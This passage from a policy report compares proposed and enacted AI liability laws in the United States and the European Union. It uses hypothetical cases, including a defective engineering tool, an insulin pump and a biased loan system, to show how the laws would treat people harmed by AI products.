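Under the AI LEAD Act, she could sue the developer in federal court and would only have to prove that a defect caused the collapse. The bill wouldn't make the engineer liable for using the tool as intended, but she could still sue him under state law. It's unclear whether the developer would owe the full $600,000 or just its share. The clause on shared fault imposes "joint and several" liability, which normally lets a victim collect the full amount from either defendant, but then limits that liability to the portion of the harm each defendant caused.

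| What Marsh could collect | Existing state law | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer careless, tool defective | $490,000 | $490,000 to $600,000 | $250,000 |
| Engineer careful, tool defective | $600,000 if the developer was negligent or the court treats the tool as a product, otherwise nothing | $600,000 | Nothing |

The gap would be wider if the engineer had spotted the weakness before anyone was hurt and Marsh had lost only money on repairs and closed tables. The AI LEAD Act counts financial injury as harm, but state negligence law often blocks claims for financial loss alone.

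The best argument for the RISE Act is that engineers will check their tools more carefully if they can't share the blame with the developer, just as pilots flew more cautiously once they could no longer sue the makers of old planes. But this applies only to mistakes that a professional can catch. If 10,000 engineers use the same tool, the developer can also fix a fault once for all of them, instead of each engineer having to find it separately.

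### What Washington can do to state claims

Most claims against AI companies arise under state law, so preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could matter more than any new right to sue. The RISE Act would override every state claim covered by its immunity. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

Congress can widen or narrow the right to sue. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute barred a patient's suit over a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale. A year later, in Wyeth v. Levine, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue over a drug's warning label, although the agency had approved that too. Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for devices but not for drugs of that kind. One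 clause in a federal AI law could likewise decide whether people like Marsh can sue.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 left the right to sue unchanged, but it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States that kept such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws, except those that protect children.

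An executive order directs federal officials, and the president has no general power to repeal state law. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. A federal agency's rule can override state law only if Congress has given the agency that power. Ordinary negligence law is also a poor target for an order about AI laws, because it applies to careless drivers as much as to AI companies. Ten states sued OpenAI in the year after Trump signed the order.

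The order could still influence lawsuits indirectly. A state that fears losing federal money might decide not to create a new right to sue. The Justice Department can also take a company's side in court, as it did for OpenAI against the New York Times.

Congress has been reluctant to go further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations. In March 2026 the White House asked for a law that would keep states' general laws but stop states from penalising a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. The families suing over the Florida State shooting could lose their claims if "penalising" included making the developer compensate victims, but they would be unaffected if it covered only fines.

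A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act followed in June, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Licensed private organisations would check large developers' compliance twice a year, and a federal centre could refer problems to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Such checks can exist alongside lawsuits, but a company that had passed them would have a reason to lobby for a clause like the one that protected Medtronic.

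### How SB 813 lost its shield

Senator Jerry McNerney's original version of California's SB 813 would have created a generous safe harbour from lawsuits. The state attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone, the defendant could have used the certificate to defeat the suit unless the harm was intentional.

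The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The committee made the same point about a certified chatbot that encouraged suicide. It also feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards, and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

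Supporters and opponents of the bill disagreed about judges' expertise. A group of academics and other AI experts supported it because they thought the technology changed too quickly for traditional agencies. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed it, replied that courts already decide whether companies have acted reasonably and could take a good certificate into account.

"In response to the concerns", McNerney agreed to give developers of certified systems a rebuttable presumption instead, which meant that a court would assume they had taken due care until someone produced evidence against them. This protection was much weaker than it sounds, because a person who sues for negligence has to produce such evidence anyway, and in a strict liability case the developer's care doesn't matter.

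The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) begins its summary with the bill's change to the right to sue. The committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025, according to Plural Policy. By January 2026, McNerney had rewritten it around a new state commission. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits among the new version's provisions, though Consumer Attorneys and the state Chamber of Commerce both still opposed it.

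Newsom signed a further revision on 9 September 2026. It drops the commission and gives an existing state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approving auditors. Audits are voluntary. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a system has been audited to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm.

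Marsh's jury could therefore hear that the balcony tool had been audited and still find its developer negligent. The clause may not change much, because a judge could probably have admitted that evidence already. It also refers only to whether an audit took place, not to what it found. A developer might try to get credit for an audit that had found serious faults, so Marsh's lawyers would need to see the report.

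### OpenAI and the Illinois bill

Illinois considered a liability shield for much larger disasters. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

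A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model. The bill lists subjects that the protocol must cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but doesn't set a standard for how good the precautions must be. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

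SB 3444 would protect AI developers from negligence suits only when the harm was catastrophic. A developer that had published and followed its protocol could be sued for negligence if its carelessness let an agent injure 99 people, but not if the agent injured 100. This is the opposite of Weil's approach, which charges companies most for the risk of the worst disasters. Even the Price-Anderson Act required nuclear operators to buy insurance, which SB 3444 doesn't require of AI developers.

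OpenAI supported the bill, as Quartz (2026) reported in April, citing Wired. The company argued that the bill would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Letting developers comply through European or federal arrangements would save them some duplication, but avoiding duplication doesn't explain why they also needed immunity. One state's immunity also makes the patchwork worse, because people hurt elsewhere might still sue under their own states' laws.

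Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026). SB 3261 would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 required too little of developers and was unlikely to pass.

In early July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and pay for an independent audit every year. The law doesn't shield developers from lawsuits, but as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out, it doesn't give injured people a new right to sue either, so their claims still depend on ordinary tort law.

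### Which arguments reached the legislators

The amendments to SB 813 are the best evidence that the debate over lawsuits has changed an American bill since 2024, because the committee recorded the objections, the author's agreement and the new wording in one document. The origin of the later clause on audits is less certain. The Assembly committee listed it among changes made to "address further stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholder. The clause matches what Consumer Attorneys had asked for a year earlier, and the group was no longer listed as an opponent, but neither fact proves that the group got the clause added.

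The suits over deaths clearly influenced the AI LEAD Act, whose findings mention teenagers who died after "being exploited by an artificial intelligence chatbot". Durbin also made the deterrence argument, predicting in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, that letting victims sue would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee published endorsements from the trial lawyers' association and the Social Media Victims Law Center, whose members and clients would benefit from the bill.

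According to the RISE Act's findings, unclear liability has slowed the use of AI in the professions. AI companies and their investors had been complaining about legal uncertainty since the fight over SB 1047, but the Act doesn't identify where the idea came from. Records show that the AI Futures Project advised Lummis's office, but not which clauses its advice changed.

Other similarities prove less. SB 813's original shield closely resembled Ball's plan for private certification and shared his phrase about heightened care, but the committee papers credit Fathom. SB 3444 took the phrase "critical harm" and two numerical thresholds from SB 1047 and used them to limit liability. In February 2026 Illinois senators also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), whose summaries follow the AI LEAD Act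 almost clause by clause. Whoever drafted them probably copied the federal bill or worked from the same draft.

None of the four main bills adopts Weil's more distinctive ideas, such as charging a company for a disaster that nearly happened or making it buy insurance before releasing a model. Anthropic, which in 2024 wanted California to rely more on liability, has since changed its emphasis. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of frontier models and the power to block unsafe releases, as in aviation regulation.

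The elections of 3 November changed the prospects of these bills more than their legal status.

| Bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Apparently still in the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| RISE Act | Apparently still in the Senate Commerce Committee |
| California SB 813 | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, with no sign of progress since |
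| Illinois product liability bills | No sign that either has passed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, in effect from January 2027 |

The two federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and both Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate then. The AI LEAD Act is more likely to be revived, because Democrats will control the new Congress and PolicyRisk lists two Republicans (Hawley and Marsha Blackburn), a Democrat (Peter Welch) and an independent (Angus King) as cosponsors. Democrats would still need Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A revived RISE Act would need at least a new start date, since the old one was 1 December 2025.

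The Illinois bills that have not passed will also lapse in January. In California, Newsom's successor will take office that month, and the new administration will decide how much an auditor must know about AI before a jury can hear about the auditor's work.

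## The European Union's two liability laws

While most of the American liability bills stalled, the European Union adopted one liability law that covers AI and abandoned another. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed both on 28 September 2022. Both were directives, which member states must write into national law.

Only the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), remains. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made negligence and other fault-based claims easier to prove, without creating a new right to sue. The Commission moved to withdraw it in February 2025.

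Both directives are meant to help people harmed by AI systems whose workings they can't examine. If a developer trains a system on poor data and the system later makes a harmful decision, even an expert may be unable to connect the two. The Commission feared that the cost of trying would stop victims from suing. Both directives therefore let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume a fact until the company disproves it. The Commission chose not to make companies prove their innocence because it thought that might hamper innovation.

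### An injury from an insulin pump

In a hypothetical case, a woman called Weber uses an insulin pump whose AI software learns from her readings and sets each dose. One night the pump gives her far too much insulin, and she has a seizure and breaks her hip.

To win against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, she has to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect injured her. Unlike Garcia, she doesn't have to argue that software is a product, because software counts as one under the directive, even when customers use it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning label doesn't make a defective pump safe. The manufacturer also remains liable for behaviour the software learned after the sale if the company still controls it.

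Weber's main difficulty is finding out what went wrong. Once she has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over the dosing log and test results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective. It must also presume this if the pump obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.

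The log might record the dose, but nobody might be able to explain why the software chose it. If the court finds that technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to her injury, Weber only has to show that what she can't prove is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the software works. The manufacturer can still win by showing, for example, that another drug caused the seizure.

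How much this helps depends on her country's standard of proof, which is often a high degree of probability. If the evidence made a defect 60 per cent likely, a court that normally requires near certainty would have rejected her claim, but under the directive she could win if the manufacturer had no good answer. In an American civil court, 60 per cent would already be enough, so the same rule would help less there.

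The AI Liability Directive would have required Weber to prove fault. She might have shown that the manufacturer trained the software on poor data, in breach of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 safety law for AI. If the breach had probably affected the dose, the court would have presumed that it did. She would still have had to prove that the dose caused the seizure. Strict liability gives her an easier claim against the manufacturer, but the AI Liability Directive could have helped her sue a hospital that ignored the instructions for monitoring the pump. It would also have let her seek evidence before deciding whom to sue.

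| | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | A defect, but not fault | Fault under national or EU law |
| Who can claim | People only | People and companies |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, and damage to property or data not used only for work (for data, not used for work at all) | Any harm that the underlying law compensates |
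| Court-ordered disclosure | After the claimant sues | Before or after, but only for AI systems the AI Act classes as high-risk |
| What a court could presume | A defect, its link to the harm, or both | A breach of duty if the defendant withheld evidence, and the link between a breach and the AI system's output |

The surviving directive would give families like the Raines some help. It covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, and it requires products to be safe even under foreseeable misuse, including by children. That would weaken a defence like OpenAI's claim that Adam misused ChatGPT. But the directive doesn't treat information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's reply is information too, and European courts will have to decide where to draw the line between an app and the ideas expressed in it, as Judge Conway did.

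The directive also exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own ignorance is no excuse. This exception matters for frontier models because it could cover an unforeseeable failure in a carefully tested model, the sort of case for which Weil wants strict liability. Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

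Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result. The exemption protects a volunteer who publishes a model, but it's less clear how courts would treat a large company that gives one away to attract business.

### A loan refused by a biased system

In another invented case, a man called Novak applies for a €15,000 loan, and the bank's AI system rejects him automatically. He suspects the system marks down people from his ethnic group. He borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, which costs him an extra €2,000.

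He can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, however strong his evidence of bias, because it excludes discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives a milder example of an excluded harm, bad career advice from a language model. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the directive after the July break-in either, because only individuals can claim and a data leak doesn't count as damage to data.

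The AI Liability Directive would have let Novak ask a court for evidence about how the developer trained and tested the system, because the AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. If he proved that the training data broke the AI Act's rules and had probably affected his score, the court would have presumed that it had. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* makes the same point about job applicants whom an AI system discriminates against.

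But the proposal had a large loophole because it didn't cover harm from a human decision based on an AI system's advice. Novak would have received none of this help if a loan officer had looked at his score and then refused him. The Commission reasoned that the harm can then be traced to a person. That's unconvincing if the officer approves hundreds of scores a day without knowing how the system produced them. A bank could also have added an officer just to avoid the rule.

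Novak can still sue under other laws. EU law on racial discrimination already makes a defendant disprove discrimination once the claimant has shown facts that suggest it. But Novak may need the bank's data to show those facts, so he has less chance of proving his case without the AI Liability Directive.

### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

The Commission had presented the AI Liability Directive as good for business, contrary to the claim that liability chills innovation. In a 2020 survey it cited, liability was the most cited external obstacle to adopting AI, named by 43 per cent of European companies that planned to do so. The Commission estimated that clearer rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025. But the estimate relied on reducing the differences between national laws, and the proposal would have left many of them in place. Each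 country would have kept its own definition of fault and could have kept rules more generous to victims.

The Commission's consultation before the proposal drew 233 responses. Consumer organisations strongly supported easing the burden of proof and wanted strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability went too far, though small companies were more open to easing the burden of proof. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) reported doubts about whether the proposal would work, whether it fitted with the AI Act and whether it would harm innovation.

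In July 2024 the Commission sent out a version of the proposed AI liability rules revised to match the final AI Act. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, worried that it overlapped with the new product liability rules. He still thought those rules left enough "loopholes" to justify continuing, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

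On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the Commission said it would consider a new proposal or a different approach. According to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, people in the industry thought the withdrawal could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation", while critics called it a "strategic mistake".

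The announcement came during a Paris summit where the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to cut red tape and the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation. Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* presents the withdrawal as part of a shift towards deregulation and competitiveness. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that American pressure may have contributed but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

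Some members of the European Parliament resisted. A week later, the internal market committee voted to keep working on the rules, as Primehitz's *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap AI liability rules* (2025) reported. The Commission still formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of the year.

The objection about duplication is fair for someone like Weber, who has a better claim under the Product Liability Directive, but not for Novak, because that directive excludes his kind of loss. The withdrawal also did little to reduce the patchwork, since claims based on fault still depend on the rules of 27 countries.

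### Liability alongside the AI Act

The Commission called safety rules and liability "two sides of the same coin". Officials can fine companies that break the AI Act, but the fines don't pay Weber's medical bills.

The two also strengthen each other. Records that the AI Act requires a company to keep can become evidence in a lawsuit. If a product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the injury that occurred, the court presumes a defect, so companies have a reason to obey the rule even when no inspector is likely to visit. Following the rules doesn't protect a company the way America's proposed RISE Act would. A pump can pass every required test and still be defective, and the manufacturer escapes liability only if the law required the feature that made the pump dangerous.

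The EU's experience therefore gives little support to the idea that legislators must choose between liability and regulation, since it has strengthened both for physical injuries. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, nevertheless sees a shift from liability towards making companies comply with rules in advance. That describes well what happened to claims like Novak's. The AI Act may prevent some biased decisions, but it won't help him much in court over one it fails to prevent.

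The combination is also weak against the largest disasters. The Product Liability Directive forbids member states to cap what a company owes, but it doesn't make companies buy insurance, so victims could still go unpaid if the developer is bankrupt. The AI Liability Directive would have required the Commission to review whether some AI systems needed strict liability and compulsory insurance, but that requirement was dropped along with the rest of the proposal.

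Nobody knows yet whether the new product rules will make AI safer. The Commission must complete its first evaluation of them by December 2030, and must include whether companies can get insurance.

### National laws in December 2026

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and many were going to be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

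If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the government over the delay. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but an AI system that changes substantially, through an update or its own continued learning, counts as a new product.

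The directive is supposed to make the rules the same across the EU, but differences have already appeared. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test for when proof is too difficult, which makes the test easier for claimants to meet.

In Germany, the argument over evidence continued after the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. At a parliamentary hearing in April, the consumer federation asked for a right to see evidence before suing, which the directive would have provided for high-risk AI. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for it because he expected companies to share evidence early if it showed that a suit was hopeless, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The chambers of commerce warned that weak protection for trade secrets could make products more expensive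 and harm Germany as a place to do business.

Parliament let courts order third parties to disclose evidence, with an expert review to protect trade secrets, but it didn't grant the right to evidence before a suit. If Weber sued the pump's manufacturer in Germany, she could also seek records from its software supplier or from the authority that monitors product safety. Novak could not use this disclosure rule against his bank, because it applies only to product liability claims.
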